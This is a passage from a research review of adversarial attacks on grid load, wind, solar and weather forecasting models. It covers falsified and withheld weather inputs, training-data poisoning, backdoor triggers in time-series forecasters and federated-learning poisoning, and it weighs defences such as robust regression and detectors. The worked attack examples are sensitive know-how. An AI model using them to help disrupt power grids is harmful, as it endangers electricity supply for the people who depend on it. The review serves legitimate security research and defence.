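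On the 14-bus grid, an attacker who knew the grid and could change temperatures by 5°F caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 days. Falsifying the forecast for a single load was enough on more than 40 days, but in a grid with so few loads, one can account for much of the demand. The greedy attacker also needs to know the limits of the plants and lines. An attacker without that knowledge, who chose loads at random, still caused shedding but had to falsify more forecasts.

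In the test on the 118-bus grid, with 5 or 10 false forecasts, the operator switched off several generators, some lines carried too much power, and some customers lost supply. The test covered a single day, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it would. To make such tests easier to run, Neema, Volgyesi and colleagues built TeSER, a testbed that connects deep-learning load forecasts to a simulator of local distribution grids.

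### Withholding inputs instead of changing them

An attacker between a weather service and a grid operator may find it easier to block data than to alter it, because blocking doesn't require repackaging the message and sending it on. In *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, Xu and Teng (2023) studied blocking attacks on a neural network that predicted a city's hourly load from the date, the time and six weather inputs (temperature, humidity, air pressure, cloud cover, wind speed and wind direction). The attacker could block any of the weather inputs but not the date and time, which the operator can check.

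The effect on the forecast depends on how the operator fills the gaps. Xu and Teng tried filling them with each input's average value and with zeros, and zeros produced larger errors. This is unsurprising because they had scaled the weather inputs to run from 0 to 1, so a zero stands for the lowest value in the data, such as the temperature in the coldest hour.

Suppose an attacker is choosing which weather inputs to withhold from a simple model that raises its load forecast by 20 MW for each degree Celsius the temperature drops, 3 MW for each km/h of wind and 1 MW for each percentage point of cloud cover. The evening is frosty, windy and clear, and the operator replaces missing inputs with averages.

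- Temperature is −5°C and the average is 10°C, so withholding it lowers the forecast by 300 MW.
- Wind is 30 km/h and the average is 10 km/h, so withholding it lowers the forecast by 60 MW.
- Cloud cover is 10% and the average is 60%, so withholding it raises the forecast by 50 MW.

An attacker who wants a low forecast can lower it by 360 MW by withholding temperature and wind data but letting the cloud data through. Withholding all three would lower it by only 310 MW. If every input were near its average, withholding data would barely change the forecast. The attack therefore works best in unusual weather, when it replaces a cold snap or heatwave with an ordinary day. This is also when the grid often has the least spare capacity.

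In a neural network the effects do not simply add up, because the effect of withholding temperature may depend on whether wind is missing too. The attacker has to compare whole sets. Xu and Teng did this with mixed-integer linear programming, a method for optimising over yes-or-no choices and ordinary numbers together. One yes-or-no variable for each weather input records whether the attacker blocks it. The network itself also has to become part of the programme. Each of its 70 hidden units computes a weighted sum a and outputs z = max(0, a), which is not linear. If a always lies between a lower limit l (below zero) and an upper limit u (above zero), the same rule can be written as four linear conditions with a variable v that is either 0 or 1:

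z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ u·v, z ≤ a − l(1 − v).

When v is 0, the first and third conditions force z to be 0. When v is 1, the second and fourth force z to equal a. The solver runs once to find the set that raises the forecast most and once to find the set that lowers it most. If the limits are valid, the solver can guarantee that no other set does more damage, whereas a gradient-based attack can miss the worst case. But six inputs give only 64 possible sets, so a computer could try them all. The method would be worth using for models with dozens of inputs that an attacker could block.

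Xu and Teng found that blocking more than three inputs had little further effect. Even when the attacker could block all six, the most damaging set usually contained three, much as in the cloud example. In a small share of hours, blocking inputs could not lower the forecast. Blocking raised the forecast about as much as changing every weather input by up to 10% of its range, but larger changes raised it much more. Lowering the forecast is more dangerous, and blocking inputs consistently lowered it more than altering them did.

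These results probably overstate the danger to a working forecast. Xu and Teng's network did not use recent load, so it relied mostly on weather data, and its error was already 6.1% with complete data. An operator would also notice the missing data. They might blame an equipment failure rather than an attack, but they could still fill the gap with yesterday's weather forecast or one from another service. Either would usually be much closer to the missing values than a long-term average, though Xu and Teng tested neither. Retraining the network on the worst gaps more than halved the deviations.

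### Restoring power after an outage

A grid is easier to disrupt when it is recovering from a blackout, because few sources are running and there is little spare capacity to handle unexpected changes. *Cyber Resilience of Three-phase Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Adversarial Attack*, the latest version of a restoration study by Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), examines an attack during such a recovery.

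Researchers tested their sparse attack, which alters only the most influential weather entries, on two forecasting models, an LSTM and an LSTM with added convolutional layers. In all 14 combinations of model and building type, changing 12 entries per step raised the mean squared error 1.7 to 4.6 times as much as a standard attack on all 72 values of one weather variable. But to choose among 72 hours of past weather, an attacker must have been altering the operator's data for three days or be able to rewrite stored records.

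Chao and colleagues then planned the restoration of a standard 123-bus local grid, split into four microgrids that restart separately and reconnect their customers in up to four stages. They falsified the load forecasts at seven buses. An optimisation program drew up the plan from those forecasts, and a second program checked whether each stage would work under the true loads. Three of the four microgrids failed at some stage. The table shows those three failures and one stage that passed.

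| Microgrid and stage | Load in the plan | True load | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microgrid 4, stage 1 | 648 kW | 669 kW | 3.1% | Passed |
| Microgrid 4, stage 2 | 2,822 kW | 2,844 kW | 0.8% | Failed |
| Microgrid 2, stage 3 | 3,004 kW | 3,013 kW | 0.3% | Failed |
| Microgrid 3, stage 3 | 1,469 kW | 1,475 kW | 0.4% | Failed |

The largest percentage gap in the table did no harm, while much smaller ones stopped the restoration, because of how the microgrids balance supply and demand. Most of their power sources hold their planned output. Only one in each microgrid, the grid-forming source, can make up the difference between the plan and the real load. In the first stage it can produce any output up to its maximum. After that, Chao and colleagues limit how much its output may change between stages, to protect the grid's frequency. In microgrid 4, the stage 2 load was 22 kW above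 the plan, and the grid-forming source could supply only 21 kW of that.

The plan failed because it set slightly wrong outputs for the other sources and left almost no margin. The false forecasts did not change the order in which the plan reconnected customers.

The result suggests a brittle plan more than a powerful attack. Chao and colleagues assume that the unaltered forecast is perfect and use it as the true load. Chen and colleagues' networks had ordinary errors of about 1.5%, two to five times the gaps that caused these failures. A restoration plan this tight would probably fail even without an attacker, especially since demand after a blackout is hard to predict. Chao and colleagues suggest that the other sources carry more of the load early on, so that the grid-forming source keeps some capacity free, and that planners allow for a range of possible loads. Both remedies would also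 help against ordinary errors. "Failed" here means that the second program found no workable solution. Chao and colleagues did not simulate the second blackout that they warn might follow.

### Whether the operator would notice

All of these attackers are supposed to avoid detection, but none of the experiments on altered weather data included a detector. Chen and colleagues judged their attack stealthy because the original and altered temperatures looked similar when graphed. Seven years later, Kortmann and Cramer still set their limit for stealth by looking at plots.

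Chao and colleagues argue that altering fewer entries makes an attack harder to detect. That is true for a check that counts changes, but it may be wrong for a check on the shape of the data. Raising a whole day's temperatures by 3°F produces what looks like a slightly different weather forecast, while raising only one hour by 3°F produces what looks like a fault. Only a test against real plausibility checks could show which is easier to catch, and the simplest check, a comparison with a second weather service, might catch both.

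Even when changes to the inputs are limited, the error in the forecast can also be large enough to notice. An experienced operator might not question a temperature 4°F too high, but could well question a forecast 1,000 MW below the load on a similar day last week. To avoid detection this way, an attacker would have to settle for a smaller error, which would cause less load shedding than in the simulations.

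### Attacks on past consumption

Attackers can reach load histories as well as weather inputs. Xu and Teng point out that earlier tests corrupted these histories with changes that were not calculated for a particular model. More recently, researchers have calculated perturbations to past consumption.

The results of Su and colleagues suggest that forecasts are harder to disrupt when each reading must have the same altered value in every forecast that uses it. Under this constraint, three standard attacks with a budget of 10% raised the mean squared error on electricity consumption data by only 5 to 8%, or 3 to 4% in root mean square error. Chen and colleagues measured six- to eightfold increases in percentage error. The comparison is loose, because the models, inputs and budgets all differ, and because Su and colleagues made the standard attacks consistent by choosing at random among conflicting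 values. On a second dataset, of readings from electricity transformers, an attack they designed for the constraint raised the mean squared error by 10.9% on average, against 6.3% for the most damaging standard attack. Even so, operators should not expect a 10% budget in one paper and a 4°F budget in another to cause similar harm.

The newest targets are pretrained forecasting models. In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who can query such a model but not see inside it, and who controls only some of the smart meters whose readings the model uses to forecast demand.

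## Laboratory tests on wind, solar and weather forecasts

Wind and solar forecasts depend on the weather more directly than load forecasts do. A wind forecast that is too high harms a grid operator in the same way as a load forecast that is too low, because both make the residual load look smaller than it will be. Most researchers have attacked wind and solar forecasts by altering the weather data that go into them. One group instead attacked the model that produces the weather forecast.

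### Two wind models, one attack budget

Heinrich and colleagues attacked two kinds of model that forecast wind power over the next eight hours. The first, a convolutional network of the type common in image recognition, uses weather maps to predict onshore wind output for all of Germany. The second, an LSTM, predicts the output of a single wind farm, and the researchers trained one for each of ten farms in Australia.

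The attacker could change only the forecast wind speeds, each by up to 0.15 standard deviations, or about 0.5 metres per second. An error of that size should never change a common German turbine's output by more than 10% of its maximum. The table gives the root mean square error as a share of installed capacity.

| Model | Unaltered wind speeds | Random noise | Calculated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
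| Germany, from weather maps | 5.24% | 5.22% | 46.18% |
| Single farms, from wind-speed series | 12.90% | 13.01% | 15.30% |

For a fleet of 50 gigawatts, the attack on the national model would raise the typical error from 2.6 to 23 gigawatts. Real turbines could not respond even a quarter as strongly to such a small change in wind, so the network, like the Swiss load models, had learned an unrealistic sensitivity. Random noise of the same size had no effect, even when the researchers tried 100 versions for each forecast and kept the worst.

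### A robustness score from 0 to 1

An attacker who wants a particular false forecast can fail to produce it and still ruin the real one. Heinrich and colleagues therefore combine two measures in what they call the Total Adversarial Robustness Score. Let E₀ and E₁ be the forecast's error before and after the attack, and let d₀ and d₁ be its distance from the attacker's target before and after. Then

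P = exp(1 − E₁/E₀) and D = exp(1 − d₀/d₁),

with both capped at 1. P falls as the forecast gets worse, and D falls as it gets closer to what the attacker wants. The score is their harmonic mean, 2PD/(P + D), which is high only if both are high.

Suppose an attack doubles the error from 5% to 10% and moves the forecast from 40 to 30 points away from the target. Then P is exp(−1) ≈ 0.37, D is exp(−1/3) ≈ 0.72, and the score is 0.49.

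The researchers tried four target shapes (rising, falling, constant and zigzag output) and four target ranges, such as 50% to 75% of capacity. The national model scored 0.01 or less for every shape and 0.10 or less for every range. It scored 0.00 even for the zigzag, which the researchers included to see how arbitrarily an attacker could steer the forecast. The farm models scored between 0.78 and 0.90.

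When an attack adds the same error to two models, the more accurate one gets a lower score, because P divides by the ordinary error. If an attack added 5 percentage points to each model's error, P would be 0.39 for the national model and 0.68 for the farm models, which had larger ordinary errors. But the attack added 41 points to the national model's error and 2.4 to the farm models', so most of the gap in their scores reflects a difference in how much the attack affected them.

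### Why the national model was so much weaker

Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the gap. For each hour it predicts, the national model uses 42,500 wind speeds, from five maps of 8,500 grid cells each. A farm model uses eight wind speeds for its whole forecast. In a linear model, the attacker's advantage over random noise grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so it would be about 206-fold for 42,500 inputs and less than threefold for eight. This fits the results well, including the finding that random noise was harmless.

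But nobody varied the number of inputs while keeping the rest of the model the same, and the farm and national models differ in other ways. The farm models also use the past 12 hours of measured output, which the attacker could not alter and which probably limits how far the forecast can be shifted. The national model is a 34-layer network trained on about five months of data, fewer than 4,000 hours. With so many more inputs than hours, very different weights can fit the data equally well, including large opposite weights on neighbouring grid cells, as in the example of the two weather stations. Retraining the national model on altered maps removed most of the weakness, even though it still had 42,500 wind speeds as inputs. A large number of inputs therefore seems to create the opportunity for an attack, with the weights determining how much damage it does.

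The wind farm models behaved much more like real turbines. In one example, the attacker had to change wind speeds by up to three standard deviations, or roughly 10 metres per second, to match the target closely. The altered wind speeds also tended to rise and fall with the false forecast, as they would if the wind had really changed.

Heinrich and colleagues suggest that a company could forecast a region more safely by adding up forecasts for individual farms, but they did not test whether this would be as accurate. They also warn that models in practical use often take in maps of air pressure, temperature and humidity as well as wind, which would give an attacker more inputs to alter.

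### Are high winds the most vulnerable times?

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial false data injection attacks on deep learning-based short-term wind speed forecasting*, attacked a neural network that predicts wind speed one to three hours ahead from the previous four hours of data. They used particle swarm optimisation, which needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients. The method starts with many altered versions of the input and repeatedly moves each one towards its own best result so far and the best result found by any of them. The search can get stuck, and in a few cases the attack barely changed the forecast.

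When the attacker could change each input by up to 5% of its value, the forecasts changed by an average of 66% one hour ahead and 114% three hours ahead. With a 1% limit, they changed by 13% and 36%.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the attack has more impact when the wind is strong. In the one-hour forecasts, it shifted the predicted speed by 3.0 metres per second in the summer sample, where the wind averaged 6.5, but by only 1.4 in the winter sample, where it averaged 2.7. Much of this difference comes from how they set the budget, which is 5% of the wind speed and so allows larger alterations in stronger wind. The shift was between 46% and 53% of the average wind speed in all four seasons, which is consistent with the error growing in step with the budget. A fixed budget in metres per second, like Heinrich and colleagues', might not produce this pattern.

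Their other argument, which does not depend on the budget, is that the same error in wind speed matters more when the wind is strong, because the power in the wind is proportional to the cube of its speed. Going from 4 to 5 metres per second adds 61 units of power (125 − 64), while going from 10 to 11 adds 331 (1,331 − 1,000).

This holds only up to around 12 or 13 metres per second, where a turbine reaches its maximum output and stronger wind adds no power. Many turbines shut down at about 25 metres per second to prevent damage. A power forecast is therefore most vulnerable in fairly strong winds and again near the shutdown speed, where a small error in wind speed can change the forecast from full output to zero. Yang and colleagues forecast only wind speed, so they did not test this.

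### Solar forecasts

*Lasso Based Schemes for Solar Energy Forecasting* (Tang, 2021) tests attacks on a neural network that predicts sunlight every 15 minutes at a solar plant in Zhejiang, China. The attacker could change each input by up to 1% of its range. Over the first week of 2020, the root mean square error was 21 watts per square metre with unaltered data, 50 under a one-step attack (FGSM) and 94 under a multi-step attack (PGD).

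The iterated attack was stronger than these figures suggest. Its 40 steps of 0.01% of the range could move an input by at most 0.4%, less than half the change the one-step attack used. The single large step evidently did much less damage than a change of that size could have done, which means this network was far from linear.

Tang's attacker had some unrealistic freedom. Four of the network's nine inputs were the month, day, hour and minute, and the attack altered these too, although an operator could check them against a clock. The attacked network also sometimes predicted negative sunlight, which a simple plausibility check would catch. At night, however, the false forecasts stayed close to zero, so they were not obviously wrong.

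Tang then fed altered data calculated using a neural network to a model based on LASSO, a regression method that drops the less useful inputs. On the Zhejiang data, the LASSO model's error rose from 25 to 74 watts per square metre. On daily averages from a weather station in Massachusetts, it rose from 14 to 91. The attack transferred between model types much better than in Su and colleagues' tests on electricity consumption data.

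The Massachusetts result is hard to reconcile with a 1% limit on input changes. If the LASSO model were roughly linear and 1% changes shifted its forecast by 77 watts, moving every input across its full range would shift the forecast by 7,700 watts, roughly twenty times the sunniest daily average in the data. Either the model responds very steeply in places or the changes were larger than intended. Somebody should repeat the test before anyone relies on the figure.

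### Avoiding a detector

As in the tests on load forecasts, most of these attackers face no detector. In *Dual-Objective Adversarial Attack on Wind Power Forecasting*, however, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a detector that learns to reproduce normal weather data and flags data that it reproduces badly. Their attacker tries to make the wind forecast as wrong as possible, with a penalty for data that the detector reproduces badly. A larger penalty makes the attack harder to detect but less harmful.

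Including a detector makes the test more realistic, but the test favours the attacker, who calculates the perturbation against the same detector that the operator uses. An operator could also compare the data with another source. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023), a review, notes that weather forecasts are usually public, so a change to only one kind of weather data would be easy to notice.

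### From a false forecast to a more expensive grid

*On Vulnerability of Renewable Energy Forecasting* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured how an attack on forecasts affects a simulated grid with 30 buses. The attacker alters weather data that a forecaster downloads from an online service. According to the review, a 10% change in the weather data more than tripled the mean absolute error of the solar forecast and cost the grid an average of over $700 every ten minutes.

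That is about $4,200 an hour. Standard versions of the 30-bus grid have loads of roughly 190 to 280 megawatts, so if the researchers used one of these, the attack added about $15 to $22 to the cost of each megawatt-hour consumed. That would be a serious loss, though a 10% change to the weather data is also a lot to allow an attacker. In some simulations the attack caused the power system to collapse.

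One false forecast may matter little on a large grid, but an attacker could falsify several at once. In *Assessment of spatiotemporally coordinated cyberattacks on renewable energy forecasting*, Ruan, Yang and colleagues (2023) modelled an attacker who chooses which wind and solar sites to target and when. Ordinary forecast errors at different sites partly cancel, but an attacker can push every forecast in the same direction. With ten equal sites, this makes the total error about three times as large. On a simulated grid with 39 buses, the researchers again found large economic losses and, in the worst cases, grid collapse. They considered both an attacker who knows the forecasting models and one who has to train surrogate models.

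### Attacking the weather forecast itself

All the attacks so far alter weather data on its way into an energy forecast. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) instead describes an attack on GenCast, Google's AI model for global weather forecasts. In 2025, the European and US weather agencies were preparing to add AI models to their forecasting systems.

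Satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations rarely measure the weather at the exact points a model uses. Weather services therefore combine the measurements with a recent short-range forecast to estimate conditions at every point on a global grid, a process called data assimilation. The weather model GenCast takes the two latest grids, 12 hours apart, and predicts the next one by starting from random noise and refining it in 40 steps. It then uses that prediction as input to forecast the following 12 hours.

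Calculating a gradient through all those steps would take too much computing power, so Imgrund and colleagues approximated each 12-hour prediction with two refining steps. They assumed the attacker has full knowledge of the model. This is more plausible for AI weather models than for a company's private load or price model, because developers have published many of the leading ones.

The researchers describe the attack as changing less than 0.1% of measurements, comparable to tampering with one satellite. In the experiments, however, the attack could alter values across the whole grid of 65,160 points. The percentages refer to the size of the added noise, compared with the normal error in the short-range forecast that goes into data assimilation. Noise of about 0.08% was enough on average to make GenCast predict extreme wind or heat at a chosen city two days later, and less than 0.05% was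 enough for extreme rain. With noise of 0.25%, the largest they allowed, the attack raised forecasts by up to

- 30.7 metres per second of wind,
- 24.6°C of temperature, and
- 221 millimetres of rain in 12 hours.

The attack could also hide real events. It removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan (2020) from the forecast for the target region and moved the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina (2005) away from New Orleans. It hid the European heatwave of 2006 less convincingly, because the altered forecast put some places around the North Sea at 5 to 10°C in midsummer. A statistical test for added noise caught at most 3.1% of the attacks that produced false extremes, even when the researchers assumed the defender knew the normal noise level exactly.

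The experiment's biggest limitation is that Imgrund and colleagues altered the weather grid after data assimilation, whereas a real attacker could alter only the measurements that go into it. They argue that one satellite could add this much noise, but an attack also needs the right pattern. If assimilation scrambles the pattern by blending the false readings with those of other satellites, the remaining error may act like random noise, which barely affected the wind power models. The researchers expect future AI systems to read raw observations directly, which would let an attacker calculate the pattern for individual measurements.

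Another obstacle is that weather services keep updating their forecasts, so an attacker may have to keep up the deception until somebody acts on it. For a day-ahead schedule or auction, the deception only has to last until the operator or trader commits.

### What this would mean for energy forecasts

Heinrich and colleagues' attacker could change wind speeds by 0.5 metres per second, but an attack on the weather model could change them by up to 60 times as much. At that scale the attacker does not need to exploit a weakness in the wind power model, because even an accurate model will turn false wind speeds into a false power forecast. Training the model to resist changes of 0.5 metres per second would not help. The same applies to load forecasts, because a 24.6°C change is about eleven times the largest temperature change in Chen and colleagues' main tests.

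Someone attacking an energy forecast would probably prefer a modest change to an extreme one. Raising a wind forecast from 6 to 9 metres per second more than triples the power in the wind, whereas raising it by 30 metres per second would make a good model predict that turbines will shut down in a storm. A modest change would also avoid a possible safeguard that checks the AI forecast against a traditional physics-based one only when the AI predicts extreme weather. Checking every forecast would be safer, and an energy company that averages several weather forecasts would dilute an error in any one of them.

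These studies cover different parts of the chain from measurement to grid.

| Part of the chain | Tested by |
|---|---|
| Altered measurements → assimilated weather grid | None of these studies |
| Altered weather grid → AI weather forecast | Imgrund and colleagues |
| Altered AI weather forecast → wind or solar forecast | None of these studies |
| Directly altered weather data → wind or solar forecast | Heinrich and colleagues, Tang, Liang and colleagues |
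| Directly altered weather data → wind or solar forecast → grid costs | Both studies led by Ruan |

The effect of an attacked AI weather forecast on a wind power forecast is still untested, but researchers could test it without access to any company's systems. The German wind data are public, and Heinrich and colleagues have published their code. Researchers would have to retrain the wind model, because it uses hourly maps with cells 10 kilometres wide, while the attacked version of GenCast produces forecasts at 12-hour intervals on a grid with points up to about 100 kilometres apart.

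## Tests that corrupt the training data

Poisoning a model's training data requires different access from the evasion attacks covered so far, which change a live feed just before a forecast. A poisoning attacker can act at any time before the next retraining, either by changing stored records or by sending false readings until the operator has stored enough of them. The damage also lasts longer. An altered temperature feed spoils only the forecasts that use it, but a poisoned model keeps making bad forecasts until somebody retrains it on clean data, even if the attacker lost access months earlier.

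### How one false reading tilts a forecast

Suppose an operator fits a straight line to five summer days. At 21, 22, 23, 24 and 25°C, the load was 5,100, 5,200, 5,300, 5,400 and 5,500 MW, so the line rises by 100 MW per degree. An attacker changes the last load reading to 6,000 MW. The operator fits the line by least squares, the standard method, which minimizes the sum of squared errors, and the line now rises by 200 MW per degree. For a 28°C day, the operator forecasts 6,400 MW instead of 5,800 MW.

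The forecast for a 22°C day is still exactly right, so a check in mild weather would miss the problem. The effect also depends on which reading the attacker alters. If the attacker adds the same 500 MW to the 23°C reading instead, the slope stays the same and every forecast rises by only 100 MW.

### The 2018 benchmark

Luo, Hong and Fang (2018), in *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, tested how four forecasting methods cope with a corrupted load history:

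- multiple linear regression, which forecasts load as a weighted sum of inputs;
- support vector regression (SVR), which disregards errors below a set tolerance;
- a neural network;
- fuzzy interaction regression, whose coefficients are ranges rather than single numbers.

They used public data from a 2012 forecasting competition and multiplied randomly chosen load readings by random factors. SVR was the most robust, closely followed by linear regression, and fuzzy regression was the least robust. All four models forecast poorly once the corruption became large. In a blog post of the same title, Hong (2017) called the work the first paper to formally address cybersecurity in load forecasting.

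A follow-up by Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022), *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*, gives a clearer idea of where linear regression fails. They trained models on hourly loads from 2005 and 2006, corrupted as in the benchmark, and forecast 2007. With clean data, linear regression had a mean absolute percentage error of 5.2%. Taking 10% as failure, it reached or came close to that point when the attacker

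- raised 5% of readings by an average of 200% (10.0%),
- raised 40% of readings by an average of 25% (9.2%), or
- cut 40% of readings by 20% (9.9%).

In each case, the share of false readings multiplied by their average change is 8 to 10%. This is expected with least squares, which roughly follows the average of the data, so a few huge errors do about as much damage as many moderate ones.

Very small attacks can make forecasts more accurate. When Luo and colleagues raised all the readings by an average of 2.5%, the error fell to 5.1%, presumably because the original forecasts were slightly too low for 2007.

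### Robust regression

The researchers behind the benchmark responded with methods that limit the pull of outlying readings. As Hong (2018) explains in *Robust regression models for load forecasting*, they tried two versions of iteratively reweighted least squares and one of L1 regression, which did best. These methods differ in their loss function, the penalty for an error of r on one training reading:

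- Least squares: r².
- L1: |r|.
- Huber: r²/2 if |r| ≤ k, and k|r| − k²/2 beyond that.
- Bisquare: (c²/6)·[1 − (1 − (r/c)²)³] if |r| ≤ c, and a constant c²/6 beyond that.

The slope of the loss determines how much a reading influences the fitted line. Under least squares, the influence grows in proportion to the reading's error, while under L1 every reading has the same influence. Huber's loss works like least squares for small errors and like L1 for large ones. Under the bisquare loss, a reading with an error above the cutoff c has no influence.

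Engineers often fit such models by reweighting. Jiao, Tang and colleagues set out the steps for Huber's method in *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method*. An engineer fits an ordinary regression, divides each error by a robust estimate of the typical error, and gives full weight to readings whose scaled error is at most 1.345 in size. A reading with a larger scaled error e gets a weight of 1.345/|e|, so one whose scaled error is ten times the threshold gets a tenth of the full weight. The engineer then refits the model with these weights, and keeps recalculating the weights and refitting until the coefficients settle.

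In the five-day example, L1 regression recovers the true line exactly, no matter how large the one false reading is. But if the attacker adds 500 MW to each of the two hottest days, the slope more than doubles. Robust regression needs a majority of accurate readings overall, and enough of them at the temperatures that most affect the slope.

Luo and colleagues' 2022 weighted SVR starts with an L1 fit. It then gives each reading a weight that falls exponentially the further its error is from the median error, so badly fitting readings have almost no influence. The table shows the percentage errors when the attacker raised a random share of readings by 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points.

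| Share altered | Linear regression | Ordinary SVR | Bisquare | L1 | Weighted SVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| 40% | 17.4 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 22.7 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| 60% | 27.4 | 12.9 | 21.9 | 10.4 | 5.8 |
| 70% | 32.5 | 19.8 | 29.2 | 20.6 | 9.6 |
| 80% | 37.2 | 28.7 | 35.3 | 31.2 | 19.3 |

The robust methods lost almost no accuracy on clean data and held up well until about half the readings were false. Ordinary SVR also did far better than linear regression here, although the two were close in the 2018 benchmark. How engineers set up an SVR may matter as much as the choice of method.

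A method can still work here when 70% of its data are false because the false readings are scattered. Some are 20% too high and others 90% too high, so the accurate 30% are still closer to one another than the false ones are. When Luo and colleagues halved the scatter but kept the average increase at 50%, the weighted SVR's error rose from 9.6% to 28%, and the other four methods did no better. They explain the effect of scatter differently, though both explanations could be true. They say that with more scatter, more of the false readings are too low, which offsets those that are too high.

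Changing readings by the same proportion also caused large errors when a smaller share was corrupted. When the attacker cut 40% of readings by exactly half, the bisquare method's error was 20.4%, barely better than linear regression's 20.9%. L1 regression had an error of 8.1% and the weighted SVR 6.2%. A competent attacker would have no reason to vary the size of the changes, so the table probably understates the errors of all the robust methods.

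None of these methods helps much if the attacker changes all the readings slightly. When Luo and colleagues raised the readings by an average of 15%, all five methods had errors between 11% and 13%, because hardly any unaltered readings were left for a robust method to give more weight to.

Newer methods try to raise the breakdown point, the largest share of false data at which a method still recovers roughly the right coefficients. In *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*, Song and Wang (2025) give each reading its own correction term, which absorbs most of a large error. They tested this on New England load data with up to 80% of readings altered, and report substantially more robust forecasts with practically no loss of accuracy on clean data. In their simulations, the breakdown point of such methods tended to fall as the number of inputs rose.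 This is a drawback for load forecasting, where even the standard regression model they used has 285 input variables.

### Would anyone store such data?

Two years of hourly data contain 17,520 readings, so an attacker who alters 70% of them has to falsify about 12,300. Random changes also produce implausible records, such as 2,000 MW at 3 pm, 3,000 MW at 4 pm and 2,000 MW at 5 pm. Most of these tests have no cleaning step to catch such records, although Luo and colleagues note that several winners of forecasting competitions cleaned their data first. The tests show how well regression methods handle bad data, including data from broken meters, but they provide little evidence about how likely an attack is to succeed.

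Jiao and colleagues also simulated a smoother "ramping" attack, which multiplies the load by a factor that rises steadily to the middle of a chosen period and then falls again. Over 20 hours, the factor could change by only two percentage points an hour and still make the load 20% too high at the peak. They modified Huber's method so that it always reduces the weight of a fixed share of readings, those with the largest errors. The modified method did better than the original when attacks were large or widespread, but an engineer has to choose the share without knowing how much of the data is false.

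Unlike random and ramping attacks, the attack in *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting* (Liang, He and Chen, 2019) is calculated against a model, which makes it an adversarial perturbation in the strict sense. Liang, He and Chen derived a formula that estimates how a regression will change after a given alteration, so they could compare many alterations without retraining the model each time. They used a search procedure to pick the most harmful ones, then used the result to attack other models too, including neural networks. The attack worked on the 2012 competition data even with outlier detection in place. According to Agah and colleagues, it worked when applied to load records, temperature records or both.

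This suggests that the random tests overstate how much data an attacker must alter. It also shows that ordinary cleaning is not a complete defence, though a calculated attack could still fail against a check that uses independent data, such as billing records. *Descriptive analytics based anomaly detection for cybersecure load forecasting* (Hong, 2019) describes work funded by the US Department of Energy on finding corrupted readings before they reach the forecast.

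### Backdoors

The poisoning attacks above make a model wrong much of the time, so an operator who compares forecasts with actual loads should eventually notice. A backdoor is harder to spot because the attacker trains the model to forecast normally unless a chosen pattern, called the trigger, appears in its input. The model then produces the forecast the attacker wants.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) say in *BACKTIME* that they were the first to plant triggers in the training data of models that forecast several related series at once. Their models read 12 time steps and predicted the next 12. They inserted a four-step trigger into the training data, followed by a seven-step target pattern, such as a cone-shaped rise and fall. A model trained on enough of these examples learns to predict the pattern after the trigger. They poisoned 3% of timestamps in 30% of the series, choosing moments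 that a model trained on unaltered data forecast badly, because those proved easier to exploit. Each chosen timestamp involves 11 altered steps, so the share of altered data in those series may be several times higher than 3%.

One of the five datasets contains readings from electricity transformers. On this dataset, the average distance between the forecast and the attacker's target fell from 2.58 for a clean model with no trigger in its input to 1.41 for a poisoned model with one. Poisoning did not increase the model's ordinary error, which was 1.25 before and 1.14 after. However, random triggers reduced the distance to 1.59, so most of the effect on this dataset did not depend on the elaborate method for calculating triggers.

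Lin and colleagues also ran two anomaly detectors on the poisoned data. The detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65 across the five datasets, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These were general-purpose detectors, and an operator's own checks might do better.

A backdoor is harder to use than ordinary poisoning because the attacker must alter the training data and later insert a trigger into the live inputs. Someone who can alter live inputs could mount an evasion attack instead, so a backdoor is useful mainly if it gives more control over the forecast or requires access to fewer inputs.

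*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack from 12 forecast steps to 720, which would be 30 days of hourly forecasts. The attack worked with as little as 1% of the training examples poisoned and changed the average clean error by less than 1%. But it assumes a much more powerful attacker, who controls the outside company that trains the model on the victim's data and can change the training procedure itself. To trigger the backdoor later, the attacker might tamper with a few smart meters.

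Further training on half of the original training data was the only defence Xiang and colleagues tried that removed the backdoor almost entirely. A company in their scenario could do this because it still has the clean data it sent out. It would be harder for a company whose own archive is poisoned. Neither study examined how the false forecasts would affect plant schedules or costs.

### Poisoning a shared model

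In federated learning, households or utilities train a shared forecasting model without pooling their data. Each participant trains a copy on its own consumption records and sends the updated parameters to a server, which averages them and returns the result for another round. This protects privacy, but the server's operator cannot inspect the records for false readings.

A participant can poison the model by falsifying its readings or the parameters it sends, and false parameters can do far more damage. Suppose ten households each estimate how much demand rises per degree of heat, and nine of them send a value of 100. If the tenth sends 1,100, the average doubles to 200. With a thousand households, the attacker could have the same effect by sending 100,100, unless the server limits the size of updates. Taking the median instead of the average would give 100 in both cases.

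Agah and colleagues describe a 2022 attack of this kind on a neural network for load forecasting, in which some participants sent poisoned parameters to the server. The researchers who designed the attack proposed detecting such participants by spectral clustering, which groups similar updates so that unusual ones stand out. In energy data, though, an unusual update may be legitimate. A home with a heat pump responds to cold weather very differently from one with a gas boiler, and a server that discards its updates would make the shared model worse for such homes.

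Some versions of federated learning have no central server. Shabbir, Manzoor and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Against Data Integrity Attacks in Decentralized Federated Load Forecasting*, studied attacks on load forecasting in this decentralised setting. With no single place to compare all the updates, each participant would have to judge the ones it receives.

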